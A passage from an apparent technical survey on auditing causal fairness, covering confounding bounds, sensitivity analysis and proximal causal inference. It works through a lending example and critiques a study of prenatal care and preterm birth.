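| Race (African-American or not) | 0, from the graph | 0, from the graph | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age (over 30 or under) | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex (male or female) | 0, from the graph | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The direct effect for age is the effect of being under 30 instead of over 30, and all the other figures go in the opposite direction. Age is the only attribute for which the intervals determine the sign of an effect along a causal path. Among defendants over 30, being younger would directly raise the chance of a high score, but the records that come with being older reduce it.

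Even these signs are hard to rely on. When Rho and colleagues estimated the effects of being older for all defendants together, the direct effect was −0.4 to 9.8 points and the effect through prior offenses was 5.1 to 24.3 points. Both intervals lie mostly or entirely on the opposite side of zero from the results for defendants over 30. The two sets of estimates cover different people, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they give an auditor little basis for a general claim about age.

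The zeros for race follow from the chosen graph, which has no directed path from race to the score. Under that graph, the whole gap must come from hidden common causes. Plecko and Bareinboim had found a detectable direct effect in data from the same county, using a graph that allowed race to affect the score. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair, because a scoring algorithm might infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against African-Americans.

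Their intervals are also not worst-case bounds. The data can't show which values within the possible range are more likely, so the middle 95% depends on the probabilities the analyst assumed at the start. In the kite example, suppose an auditor at first treats all values of p from 0 to 0.4 as equally likely. Even with unlimited records, the 95% interval for the effect would be 0.126 to 0.354. This interval would exclude the effects in both populations used earlier to show that the effect is unidentifiable, although both populations fit the records. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled values, which is the better choice if the auditor wants to clear someone of a charge.

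### Assuming a limit on hidden confounding

If hidden confounding makes an interval too wide to be useful, an auditor can use *sensitivity analysis* to find how strong the confounding would have to be to change the verdict. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses a number, Γ, to limit the strength of the confounding. With two groups, Γ limits how much a hidden variable can change the odds that a person belongs to group 1. At Γ = 1 the variable can't change those odds, and at Γ = 2 it can at most double or halve them.

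Suppose a lender approves 60% of group 1, and the auditor wants to know what share of group 0 would have got loans if they had belonged to group 1. Without hidden confounding, the answer is also 60%. At Γ = 2, it could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Schröder and colleagues break the direct, indirect and spurious effects into pieces that each involve only one such change of group, then bound each piece and combine the bounds.

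An auditor might choose Γ by assuming that no hidden variable matters more than some measured one, or might raise Γ until the interval reaches zero. Schröder and colleagues describe that value as the amount of confounding necessary to consider the data fair. That description is too generous to the lender, because an interval that reaches zero shows only that a zero effect is possible.

A more serious limitation is that every hidden confounder in their graph affects both group membership and another variable. Financial caution affects savings and approval but not group membership, so the analysis doesn't cover it. An auditor could correctly set Γ to 1 and still get a precise but wrong estimate of the direct effect. The job-loss example from the mortgage audit had the same structure.

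Schröder and colleagues also use their bounds to train models, penalizing a model for the worst unfairness the assumed confounding would permit. They tried this on a US survey of prison inmates, predicting sentence lengths for drug offenders. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white than for white offenders, while the penalized model predicted similar sentences for both. Nobody knows the true path effects in that survey, so the experiment can't show whether the bounds were right.

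Errors in the records can matter as much as hidden confounding. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) applied the response-type approach to 14 standard fairness datasets. They examined proxy outcomes, such as a new conviction used in place of a new crime, and people missing from the data. They also considered policies that change the outcome, such as a bank's interest rates, which affect whether borrowers repay. Their main experiments measured fairness by simple comparisons between groups, not by path-specific effects.

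Measures that depend on the recorded outcome were the most fragile. One model trained on the Adult data was meant to have equal error rates for both groups. If up to 5% of the outcomes were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the difference in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible. Equality of approval rates was more robust. This is another reason to audit a lender's score or decision instead of repayment where possible.

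### When the graph is in doubt

All these intervals depend on the graph. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of gender on death among 299 patients with heart failure. They compared a graph drawn with a medical expert's help with the graphs that four discovery algorithms produced from the data. The best algorithm recovered 10 of the 27 links between variables in the expert's graph, and FCI recovered 7.

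The estimated direct effect of gender was −6.9 percentage points under the expert's graph and 3.2 under the FCI graph. The estimated indirect effect changed from −4.5 to 5.0. Only one variable, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both graphs. The expert's other mediators were all sources of spurious association in the FCI graph.

The reversals in sign are less striking given how imprecise the estimates were. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects were above 39 points. That graph also came from a single expert and contained cycles, which the standard methods don't allow. The change in the variables' roles is more informative because it alters which differences count as effects of gender, and a larger sample wouldn't necessarily make the two graphs agree.

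The algorithm of Rho and colleagues can handle this uncertainty by pooling samples from several candidate graphs, but the pooled interval may hide disagreement between the graphs. With more than 40 graphs, each one supplies less than 2.5% of the samples, so a 95% interval could exclude every sample from one of them. It is safer to calculate a separate interval for each graph the auditor considers plausible, and to uphold or dismiss the charge only if the verdict is the same under all of them.

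## How two proxies can replace an unmeasured confounder

Intervals often become too wide to be useful when a hidden variable, such as financial caution (U), affects several recorded ones. An analyst who has measured imperfect signs of that variable can sometimes get a single value instead by using *proximal causal inference*, which requires two confounding proxies, Z and W. Statisticians first developed this method for the total effect of an ordinary treatment, so in the following example A is a treatment and there are no mediators.

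A lender offers its borrowers a free budgeting course and wants to know how many would make every payment on time if all of them took it. A is 1 for borrowers who take the course, and Y is 1 for borrowers who pay on time. Cautious people are more likely to take the course and would be more likely to pay on time even without it, so a simple comparison overstates the benefit. The lender has no record of how cautious each borrower is, but it knows who reads its newsletter, which advertises the course, and who had already insured their belongings.

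### The roles of Z and W

Newsletter reading can serve as the treatment-side proxy, Z, and insurance as the outcome-side proxy, W. Cautious people tend to do both. The newsletter may also persuade people to take the course, and insurance may help people pay on time, for instance after a burglary. But the newsletter must not affect payments except through the course, and neither the newsletter nor the course may affect who has insurance. Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, state the requirements as three conditions:

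- Among people with the same U, A and X, Y is independent of Z.
- Among people with the same U and X, W is independent of both Z and A.
- Among people with the same U and X, Y(a) is independent of A.

The last condition means that U and X together include every confounder of A and Y. Nobody can check these conditions directly, because they all involve U.

Timing can make these assumptions easier to believe. The borrowers bought their insurance before the course, so the course can't have caused them to buy it. In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) give the example of air pollution and hospital admissions, where pollution after the admissions could be Z and admissions before the pollution could be W. Cui and colleagues describe a study of Covid-19 vaccines that used earlier immunization visits as Z and later diagnoses, such as injuries,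 as W. The vaccine should not prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer of them, the difference presumably reflects what kind of people get vaccinated.

### The bridge equation

The lender could simply adjust for both proxies as if they were confounders. This usually leaves some bias, because people with the same newsletter and insurance records can still differ in caution. A proximal analysis instead requires a *bridge function*, h(w, a, x), that satisfies

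E[Y | z, a, x] = Σ h(w, a, x) · P(w | z, a, x)

for every value of Z, where the sum runs over the values of W. The function gives each person a number that depends on their W, A and X. Among people with the same Z, A and X, the average of those numbers must equal the average outcome. Everything in the equation except h comes from the data, so the analyst can solve for h.

The solution also holds at each level of U, although U does not appear in the equation. Among people with the same U, A and X, Z carries no further information about either Y or W. Both sides of the equation are therefore averages over U with the same weights, P(u | z, a, x). Subtracting one side from the other gives

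Σ g(u) · P(u | z, a, x) = 0, where g(u) = E[Y | u, a, x] − Σ h(w, a, x) · P(w | u, x)

for every z. *Completeness* is the assumption that a function of U can average to zero at every value of Z only if the function itself is zero. So g(u) is zero, which means that the average of h equals the average outcome at every level of U. Averaging over the whole population then gives a formula without U:

E[Y(a)] = Σ h(w, a, x) · P(w, x)

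Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) proved this result in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*. The bridge equation may have several solutions, but they all give the same E[Y(a)].

If the variables are categorical, completeness requires Z to have at least as many categories as U. Suppose caution has three levels and Z has two. Among people who take the course, 30% of both newsletter readers and non-readers are in the middle level, and the two groups differ only in how the rest split between low and high. An h that is 3 percentage points too low at both extremes and 7 points too high in the middle would then fit both groups perfectly. If half of all borrowers are in the middle level, the estimate for the whole population would be 2 points too high.

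Analysts can't count the levels of an unobserved variable. Cui and colleagues mention an argument that completeness commonly holds, because distributions that violate it are arbitrarily close to ones that satisfy it. This is only mildly reassuring, since an analyst whose data barely satisfy completeness will get very imprecise estimates.

Even when Z has too few categories, Miao and colleagues can sometimes test whether A has any effect. If A has no effect, the same function of W must solve the bridge equation for both values of A. When U and W each have three levels, a two-level Z is enough for this test, but the test does not give the size of the effect.

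### A worked example with yes-or-no variables

The next example gives caution two levels, leaves out X, and covers only people who take the course. Of these, 80% of newsletter readers and 30% of non-readers are cautious. Among the cautious, 90% have insurance and 70% pay on time, compared with 20% and 30% of the others. The lender knows none of these figures, only the following ones.

| People who take the course | Share with insurance | Share who pay on time |
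|---|---|---|
| Newsletter readers (Z = 1) | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Non-readers (Z = 0) | 0.41 | 0.42 |

There is one bridge equation for each row:

0.76 · h(1) + 0.24 · h(0) = 0.62

0.41 · h(1) + 0.59 · h(0) = 0.42

The solution is h(1) = 0.757 and h(0) = 0.186. Among cautious people, the average of h is 0.9 × 0.757 + 0.1 × 0.186 = 0.70. Among the others, it is 0.2 × 0.757 + 0.8 × 0.186 = 0.30. These are the correct payment rates, although the lender never observed who was cautious.

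If half of all borrowers are cautious, 55% have insurance, and the share who would pay on time if everyone took the course is 0.55 × 0.757 + 0.45 × 0.186 = 0.50. If 80% of the people who actually take the course read the newsletter, 58% of those who take it pay on time, because cautious people are overrepresented among them. Ordinary adjustment for insurance would lower that figure only to 54%.

The lender still doesn't know how insurance depends on caution. If insurance can affect payments directly, the same records could come from a population where 80% of cautious people and 30% of others have insurance, and 64% of cautious people and 36% of others pay on time. The bridge function and the answer of 0.50 would be the same. Kuroki and Pearl's earlier work required that the data determine how the proxy depends on the confounder, and Miao and colleagues removed that requirement.

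### Weak proxies

In the example, h(1) and h(0) differ by 0.20/0.35, which is the gap in payments between readers and non-readers divided by the gap in insurance. If insurance is only weakly related to caution, the denominator is small, so an error in it changes the result more. The next table compares the original proxy with a weaker one, which 30% of readers and 20% of non-readers have, and shows what happens with each if the lender's estimate of every insurance rate is wrong by three percentage points.

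| | Strong W, exact | Strong W, with errors | Weak W, exact | Weak W, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured readers | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Insured non-readers | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Insured, all borrowers | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| h(1) | 0.757 | 0.806 | 2.02 | 4.27 |
| h(0) | 0.186 | 0.117 | 0.02 | −0.73 |
| Estimated share paying on time | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

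With exact figures, the weak proxy works as well as the strong one. An h(1) of 2.02 is acceptable because h need not be a probability. But the errors move the strong proxy's estimate by 2 points and the weak proxy's by 12, leaving the weak proxy's estimate further from the truth than the uncorrected 58%. The errors all go in unfavorable directions, but an error of three points is only about one standard error for a share estimated from 250 people.

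A larger sample reduces these errors but does not help if a proxy violates the conditions. Suppose the lender recorded insurance after the course instead of before, and the course raised the insurance rate by 10 points at each level of caution. If half of all borrowers take the course, the estimate is 0.47 with the strong proxy and 0.40 with the weak one, however many borrowers there are. A weak proxy therefore magnifies the bias from a wrong causal assumption as well as sampling error.

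Combining many weak proxies can reduce sampling error. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) develops an estimator for many weak treatment-side proxies and one outcome-side proxy, but every proxy must still satisfy the independence conditions.

### Weights built from Z

Analysts also correct for confounding by giving more weight to treated people whose characteristics make treatment unlikely. If half of all borrowers take the course, the figures above imply that 70% of cautious borrowers and 30% of others do. The ideal weights for borrowers who take the course would then be 1/0.7 = 1.43 for the cautious and 1/0.3 = 3.33 for the others, but the lender can't tell which borrowers are cautious.

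Cui and colleagues show that Z can supply the weights. They define a second bridge function, q(z, a, x), by the equation

E[q(Z, a, x) | w, a, x] = 1 / P(a | w, x)

for every w. The proof is similar to the earlier one, except that W must now satisfy the completeness condition. In the example, q is 1 for newsletter readers and 6 for non-readers. Of the people who take the course, 91% of the cautious and 53% of the others are readers, so the average weights are 1.43 and 3.33, as they should be. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 6 × 0.42) = 0.50, where the first 0.5 is the share of borrowers who take the course.

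An analyst can combine the two functions by adding the average of h over everyone to the average of h's errors among treated people, weighted by q. If the lender wrongly set h to 0.58 for everyone, the weighted errors would average −0.08 and bring the estimate back to 0.50. If h were right and q wrong, the errors would average zero among both readers and non-readers, so the weights would not matter.

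This property, called *double robustness*, protects an analyst who has the wrong formula for one of the bridge functions, but not one who has chosen invalid proxies, because both functions rely on the same independence conditions.

### Why continuous variables make the problem harder

When W and Z are continuous, the sum in the bridge equation becomes an integral, and there is a separate equation for every value of Z. This is a Fredholm integral equation of the first kind. It is usually *ill-posed*, which means small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution.

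This is because averaging over W blurs h. If W follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 among people with the same Z and A, a ripple of height 1 in h that repeats every 2.1 units of W shrinks to a height of 0.011 in the average outcomes. A ripple that repeats every 1.6 units shrinks to 0.0004. The analyst has to reverse this blurring to solve the equation, so an error of 0.0004 in the average outcomes can produce a ripple of height 1 in h. The final estimate may be less affected than h, because it averages over W again.

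Miao and colleagues call estimation without a parametric model "very challenging", so researchers usually assume that h has a simple form. If h is linear, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues estimate the effect with just two ordinary regressions. The first predicts W from Z, A and X. The second regresses Y on A, X and the predicted W, and the coefficient of A is the estimated effect. If the predicted W has no association with Y in this regression, there is no evidence in the data of confounding by U.

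Machine learning allows more flexible forms for the two bridge functions, but both estimates must then converge fast enough as the sample grows. Cui and colleagues warn that this may not be feasible when there are many covariates or the equation is badly ill-posed.

### From total effects to mediation

*Proximal mediation analysis* (Dukes, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) extends the method to direct and indirect effects with a single mediator, M. One of its examples is Job Corps, a US training program that might reduce crime by helping people find work. Motivation is a possible U, since it could affect who joins, who finds work and who commits crimes.

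Dukes and colleagues need to estimate E[Y(1, M(0))]. They fit one bridge function to the outcomes of people with A = 1, fit a second to the first function's values among people with A = 0, and average the second over the population. The same two proxies can be used in both fits, but the conditions are stricter than before. Z and W must not affect M, and M must not affect W. They also derive two versions that use weights, and an estimator that is consistent if the bridge functions for any one of the three versions are correct.

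The proxies replace only the missing information about U. The method still requires cross-world independence, meaning that among people with the same U and X, the mediator under A = 0 must be independent of the outcome under A = 1. It also assumes no intermediate confounder. In the lending graph, credit history affects both savings and approval, so an auditor can't use this method to isolate the effect through savings. The auditor could, in principle, use it for the joint effect through credit history and savings. Bai and colleagues, in their study of preterm birth, nest further bridge functions to handle the path A → M → Y with an intermediate confounder.

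A related extension deals with harmful exposures, where it may make little sense to imagine exposing everyone. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (Bai, Cui and Sun, 2025) compares the actual average outcome with E[Y(A, M(0))], the average outcome if people kept their own exposure but had the mediator value they would have had without it. The paper found that hazardous drinking raised the risk of depression through depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from oneself. Its method also allows a second hidden confounder, which affects A and Y but not M and needs no proxies.

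In lending, this comparison would show how much the approval rate would change if members of group 1 had the savings they would have had in group 0, while the lender still treated them as members of group 1. That may be closer to a realistic policy than placing everyone in group 1. The method still assumes there are no intermediate confounders.

The same work also covers causes that nobody can directly change, such as chronic pain. It replaces the pain with the doctor's perception of it, which determines what the doctor prescribes. The substitute must carry the whole effect of A on M. A lender's perception of an applicant's race could not explain how much the applicant had saved, so substituting it for race would not answer critics who doubt that one can meaningfully switch a person's race.

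### One proxy, or proxies without assigned roles

An analyst who puts a variable in the wrong role can get a precise but wrong answer. For example, a variable that affects the outcome directly may be valid as W but not as Z. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) treats different assignments of roles as competing causal hypotheses, each of which needs its own justification. Several recent methods relax the requirements for these roles or need fewer proxies, but each adds another assumption.

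The mildest way to relax the proxy assumptions is to allow some of the proxies to be invalid. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) shows how to identify the effect when fewer than half of the candidate treatment-side proxies are invalid, even if the analyst doesn't know which ones.

*Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) uses only one proxy, but the analyst must already know how it depends on U. The proxy must not affect the outcome, although the usual W may. In the budgeting example, a lender who knew that 90% of cautious people and 20% of others had insurance would not need the newsletter. Since 69% of the people who take the course have insurance, 70% of them must be cautious, and the lender can then calculate the rest from the payment rates of insured and uninsured people. If the lender mistakenly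 used 30% instead of 20%, the answer would be 0.48 instead of 0.50.

For continuous variables, Vollmer and colleagues assume that the proxy is a one-to-one function of U plus independent noise. A proxy that depended on the square of U would not qualify, because it would not distinguish positive from negative values of U. Vollmer and colleagues also describe an existing method, single-proxy control, that does not require the analyst to know how the proxy depends on U. This method identifies the effect of a yes-or-no treatment only for the people who received the treatment.

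*Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (Saha, Bates and Shah, 2026) presents a method that does not require proxies to have separate roles, provided there are at least three. All the proxies may affect both the treatment and the outcome, but U must have a limited number of categories, and the proxies must be independent of one another among people in the same category. The analyst can then use the patterns of agreement among the proxies to work out how common each category is and how each proxy is distributed within it. From these, the analyst calculates the probability that a person belongs to each category, and then estimates the treatment and outcome models. The method also restricts the form of those models, and its main version is for continuous treatments, whereas group membership is categorical.

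Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, uses neither proxy roles nor bridge equations. The analyst sets aside one block of proxies and compresses the others and X into a summary. The summary achieves balance if, among people with the same summary, neither X nor the block set aside helps predict who received the treatment. If it does, the analyst adjusts for the summary in the ordinary way. The block must not affect the treatment, and it must capture every difference in U that matters for the average outcome. The other proxies must be informative enough to achieve balance, which a few noisy yes-or-no measurements probably would not be. Jung bounds the bias from imperfect balance, but the bound includes an unobservable factor.

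Jung tested the method on simulated data and on real datasets with an artificial confounder. On the real datasets, methods that require roles to be specified were accurate when the roles were correct and much less accurate when they were wrong. Proximal balancing was the most accurate on one dataset and among the top three on the other two. The simulations included a block that could pass the balance check and still lead to the wrong effect, so passing the check does not prove that a block is valid.

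When the valid block is unknown, Jung tries many ways of splitting the proxies and takes the most common answer. This works only if the valid splits outnumber those that agree on any particular wrong answer. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* points out that splits that misclassify the same variable may share the resulting error, so many agreeing splits can provide very little independent evidence.

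## Proxies for a hidden confounder when the intermediate variable is measured

Credit history (L) is usually in the lender's files, so an auditor who wants the effect along A → M → Y can adjust for it. The adjustment gives the wrong answer if an unmeasured trait, such as financial caution (U), affects both credit history and savings. In the following invented population, half of each group is cautious, and the lender approves everyone who has savings or a good credit history.

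| | Good history in group 0 | Good history in group 1 | Savings among people with poor histories, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Not cautious | 30% | 30% | 10% |

Group membership has no direct effect on savings here, so the effect along A → M → Y is zero. But the formula of Miles and colleagues gives −7 percentage points. In group 0, 35% of people with poor histories have savings. In group 1 only 17.5% do, because most cautious people there have good histories, so few of the people with poor histories are cautious. The formula counts this difference as an effect of group membership.

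Miles and colleagues allow for a hidden common cause of L and Y, but not for one that also affects A or M. Bai and colleagues allow the hidden common cause, U, to affect all four variables and use two confounding proxies, Z and W, to correct for it.

### What the method assumes

The target is again E[Y(1)] − ψ, where ψ = E[Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))] is the average of the nested counterfactual. The proximal method for total effects already gives E[Y(1)], so only ψ requires new work. The table lists the independence conditions, where ⊥ means "is independent of".

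| Condition | Meaning in the lending example |
|---|---|
| {Y(a, m), L(a)} ⊥ A, given U and X | Nothing else hidden links group membership with credit history or approval |
| Y(m) ⊥ M, given L, A, U and X | Nothing else hidden links savings with approval |
| M(a, l) ⊥ {L, A}, given U and X | Nothing else hidden links savings with credit history or group membership |
| {Y(a, m), L(a)} ⊥ M(a*, l), given U and X | Savings under one value of A are unrelated to credit history and approval under the other |
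| W ⊥ {A, L, M}, given U and X | W is related to group membership, credit history and savings only through U and X |
| Z ⊥ {W, L, M, Y}, given A, U and X | Z is related to the other variables only through A, U and X |

The fourth condition is cross-world independence. The proxies don't make it easier to check, and it now also involves U, which nobody can observe. Bai and colleagues also require that people with any given U and X could belong to either group and have any credit history and level of savings.

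Completeness requires Z to capture every feature of U in three sets of people: members of group 1 with the same credit history and savings, members of group 0 with the same credit history, and group 1 as a whole. A proxy could easily be informative about caution in a whole group but nearly useless among people with similar files.

One pair of proxies is enough for the whole calculation, as long as U includes the hidden causes of credit history and savings.

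### Three nested bridge functions

Miles and colleagues' formula averages group 1's approval rates over group 0's savings at each credit history, then averages the results over group 1's credit histories. Bai and colleagues follow the same order, but at each step they solve for a function of W that gives the right average at every level of U.

The function h₂ comes first and replaces the outcome:

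E[Y | A=1, M, L, Z, X] = E[h₂(W, M, L, X) | A=1, M, L, Z, X]

This is the earlier bridge equation with credit history and savings held fixed. It averages over everything else that makes approvals vary among similar people in group 1. At each level of caution, the average of h₂ is the approval rate that people in group 1 with that credit history and those savings would have.

Next, the auditor averages away savings by solving for h₁:

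E[h₂(W, M, L, X) | A=0, L, Z, X] = E[h₁(W, L, X) | A=0, L, Z, X]

Switching to A=0 gives people the savings pattern of group 0 while the lender still treats them as members of group 1. Averaging h₂ over people in group 0 with a given history would not be enough, because they may be more or less cautious than people in group 1 with the same history. This was the mistake in the opening example. The function h₁ avoids this by keeping the answers for different levels of caution separate.

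Credit history then drops out in the equation for h₀, which returns to group 1:

E[h₁(W, L, X) | A=1, Z, X] = E[h₀(W, X) | A=1, Z, X]

At each level of caution, h₀ averages h₁ over the credit histories found in group 1. Averaging h₀ over the whole population then gives ψ = E[h₀(W, X)]. As with total effects, the equations may have several solutions, but all of them give the same ψ. The auditor estimates each function from the one before it, so an error in h₂ carries over into h₁ and h₀.

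### Weights, hybrids and the combined estimator

The auditor can also reach ψ by weighting real outcomes. This requires three functions of Z:

E[A·q₀(Z, X) − 1 | W, X] = 0

E[(1 − A)·q₁(Z, L, X) − A·q₀(Z, X) | W, L, X] = 0

E[A·q₂(Z, M, L, X) − (1 − A)·q₁(Z, L, X) | W, M, L, X] = 0

The weights q₀ make group 1 resemble the whole population in caution. The weights q₁ then make group 0 resemble that reweighted group in both caution and credit history. Finally, the weights q₂ are applied to group 1 and give it the savings pattern of group 0, so the weighted average of group 1's actual outcomes is ψ. As with total effects, the weights require completeness of W instead of Z. With the equations written this way, the auditor does not need to model the probability of belonging to each group.

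There are also two hybrid routes, which start with outcome functions and finish with weights.

| Route | Functions it needs | Formula for ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | h₂, h₁, h₀ | E[h₀] |
| Weighting | q₀, q₁, q₂ | E[A·q₂·Y] |
| Hybrid through h₁ | h₂, h₁, q₀ | E[A·q₀·h₁] |
| Hybrid through h₂ | h₂, q₀, q₁ | E[(1 − A)·q₁·h₂] |

Bai and colleagues combine all six functions in one estimator, the sample average of

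h₀ + A·q₀·(h₁ − h₀) + (1 − A)·q₁·(h₂ − h₁) + A·q₂·(Y − h₂)

They call it *quadruply robust* because it converges on ψ if the functions in any one row of the table are correct, even if the auditor doesn't know which row that is. Suppose h₂, h₁ and q₀ are correct and the rest are wrong. The terms with q₁ and q₂ then average zero whatever those weights are, and the term with q₀ replaces the faulty h₀ with a correctly weighted h₁. (One formula in the paper has 1 − A instead of A in the last term. This is apparently a misprint, since the estimator itself has A.)

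All four routes fail if the auditor gets both h₂ and q₀ wrong, because every row contains at least one of them. The auditor also estimates these two functions first, and the other functions in their chains depend on them.

Bai and colleagues use machine learning for more flexible estimates. To reduce overfitting, they split the data into parts and evaluate the estimator on each part with functions learned from the others. Errors in the six functions affect the final estimate mainly through five products: h₂ with q₂ and q₁, h₁ with q₁ and q₀, and h₀ with q₀. It is therefore enough for each error to shrink faster than the fourth root of the sample size grows. With 10,000 records, two errors of about 0.1 would contribute only about 0.01. It is less clear whether the errors shrink that fast in practice, since each bridge equation may be ill-posed and the auditor has to solve three in a row.

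### What the simulations test

In the main simulations, Bai and colleagues generated 500 datasets of 1,000 people and deliberately used the wrong form for some functions. The table gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true ψ.

| Functions with the correct form | Outcome | Weighting | Hybrid through h₁ | Hybrid through h₂ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 95.0% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
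| h₂, h₁, h₀ | 95.2% | 5.8% | 64.8% | 84.2% | 95.4% |
| q₀, q₁, q₂ | 59.6% | 96.0% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 95.4% |
| h₂, h₁, q₀ | 45.4% | 6.0% | 96.0% | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| h₂, q₀, q₁ | 82.2% | 11.6% | 87.2% | 95.2% | 96.6% |

The combined estimator's coverage stayed between 95.2% and 96.6%, close enough to 95% for chance to explain the difference. The weighting route did far worse than the others when its functions were wrong, with coverage as low as 5.8%. The combined estimator gives up some precision in exchange for protection against wrong functions. Its intervals were about 21% longer than the outcome route's when all six functions were correct.

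Further simulations used machine learning, with 300 datasets at each sample size. The mean squared error of the combined estimator fell from 0.141 with 200 people to 0.038 with 1,000 and 0.020 with 2,000. The outcome route was slightly better with 200 people, at 0.139, but worse with larger samples. The weighting route's error fell only from 0.129 with 1,000 people to 0.121 with 2,000.

All the simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions, including the conditions on Z and W. The wrong functions in the table therefore misstate the shape of a relationship, for example by leaving out a curve, rather than what causes what. Quadruple robustness, like double robustness, does not protect against invalid proxies. The 95% coverage shows that the estimator works when the proxies are valid, but whether an auditor's proxies are valid is a harder question that the simulations don't address.

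### Prenatal care and preterm birth

Bai and colleagues applied the method to 174,042 US birth records from 2016 to 2024 for Asian mothers living outside California. A is adequate prenatal care, L is smoking during pregnancy, M is preeclampsia and Y is preterm birth. X includes the mother's education and any earlier preterm birth. U includes factors missing from the records, such as income, housing, chronic stress, violence and racism. Z is marital status and W is hypertension from before the pregnancy.

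The combined estimate is that good care reduces the risk of preterm birth by 0.06 percentage points through preeclampsia alone (95% interval 0.03 to 0.07), or about six births in 10,000. The other four routes give reductions of 0.03 to 0.05 points. Bai and colleagues say their result fits "epidemiological intuition" better than the earlier findings of a harmful effect. But the routes share the same proxies, so their agreement is weak support for the result.

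The choice of W is the main difficulty. For pre-pregnancy hypertension to serve as W, it must have no effect on preeclampsia, and the two must be unrelated among women with the same U and X. But they are closely related clinically. *Prevention Starts in the Womb* cites a meta-analysis of 55 studies, which found that women with chronic hypertension were 7.7 times as likely as others to develop preeclampsia. *Epidemiology and Associated Factors of Superimposed Preeclampsia in Pregnant Women* reports that 20% to 60% of women with chronic hypertension develop preeclampsia, and that the risk rises with the severity of the hypertension. The US Preventive Services Task Force lists chronic hypertension as a high-risk factor and recommends low-dose aspirin for women who have it.

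A strong association does not prove a direct effect. Bai and colleagues regard hypertension as a sign of underlying cardiovascular susceptibility, which they could count as part of U. If that susceptibility caused both conditions and high blood pressure itself had no effect, W could still be valid. *What are the metabolic precursors which increase the risk of pre-eclampsia* gives some support for caution about the mechanism. It suggests that high resistance in small blood vessels may damage the placenta, but notes that this is very hard to test and that a diagnosis of hypertension can reflect several different conditions.

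Evidence from a randomized trial makes this defense harder to accept. The CHAP trial assigned 2,408 pregnant women with mild chronic hypertension either to drug treatment or to no treatment unless their blood pressure became severe. *The impact of antihypertensive treatment of mild to moderate hypertension during pregnancy* reports that treatment lowered the combined risk of severe preeclampsia, preterm birth, placental abruption and death of the baby around birth. This result doesn't isolate the effect on preeclampsia, but changing blood pressure did change the combined outcome, so blood pressure is probably more than a sign of something else.

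The defense also creates a problem for Z, because if U contains both social hardship and cardiovascular susceptibility, marital status has to capture both. But Bai and colleagues say it mainly reflects socioeconomic support. *Births Data Summary*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) guide to the fields in these records, lists only two substantive values each for marital status and pre-pregnancy hypertension. With categorical variables, completeness would allow U at most two levels, which is very few for a mixture of income, stress, racism and vascular health.

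The way hospitals fill in the records is a separate problem, because it makes W and M appear together less often in the data than they occur together in patients. Under CDC's *Guide to Completing the Facility Worksheet for the Certificate of Live Birth*, staff record either pre-pregnancy or gestational hypertension, with the instruction "Do not check both." Preeclampsia belongs to the gestational category and has no field of its own. Gregory (2026), in *Trends and Characteristics in Gestational Hypertension*, confirms that the categories are mutually exclusive and notes that staff have no explicit guidance for women who seem to fit both. The data may therefore show no preeclampsia for a woman with chronic hypertension who develops it.

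If hospitals follow the instruction and M comes from the gestational field, no woman with recorded preeclampsia has W = 1, so W is constant among these women and carries no information about U. The equation for h₂ then has a solution only if preterm birth is equally common among married and unmarried women with preeclampsia who have the same care, smoking status and X. There is no reason to expect this if U affects preterm birth. A simple linear model for h₂ would still produce an estimate, because it would apply the relationship between W and preterm birth found among women without preeclampsia.

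An analyst could avoid both problems with hypertension by restricting the study to women who did not have it before pregnancy, but would then need a different W. Preeclampsia records would also remain unreliable. Gregory cites two earlier studies in which birth certificates captured only 20% to 50% of gestational hypertension cases. Later efforts may have improved the records, but nobody has assessed whether they did.

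Another doubt concerns the measure of prenatal care. Bai and colleagues use an index based on when care began, the number of visits and the baby's gestational age at delivery. Gestational age also determines whether a birth is preterm, so A depends partly on Y. A may also depend on M, because CDC instructs staff to count a visit for each week a woman spends in the hospital for pregnancy-related reasons, which could include preeclampsia. The method assumes that influence runs only from care to preeclampsia to birth, and no proxy for U can correct for influence in the opposite direction. For all these reasons, the 0.06 points are better read as a demonstration of the calculation than as an estimate of the effect of prenatal care.

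### When the outcome is a known score

An audit of a deployed model avoids some of these difficulties. The following derivation is original and does not appear in Bai and colleagues' paper.

Suppose the score is Y = f(A, L, M, X), where f is the lender's program and the auditor has every input. Among members of group 1 with the same L, M and X, the score is always f(1, L, M, X), whatever their values of U and Z. The auditor can therefore set

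h₂(W, M, L, X) = f(1, L, M, X)

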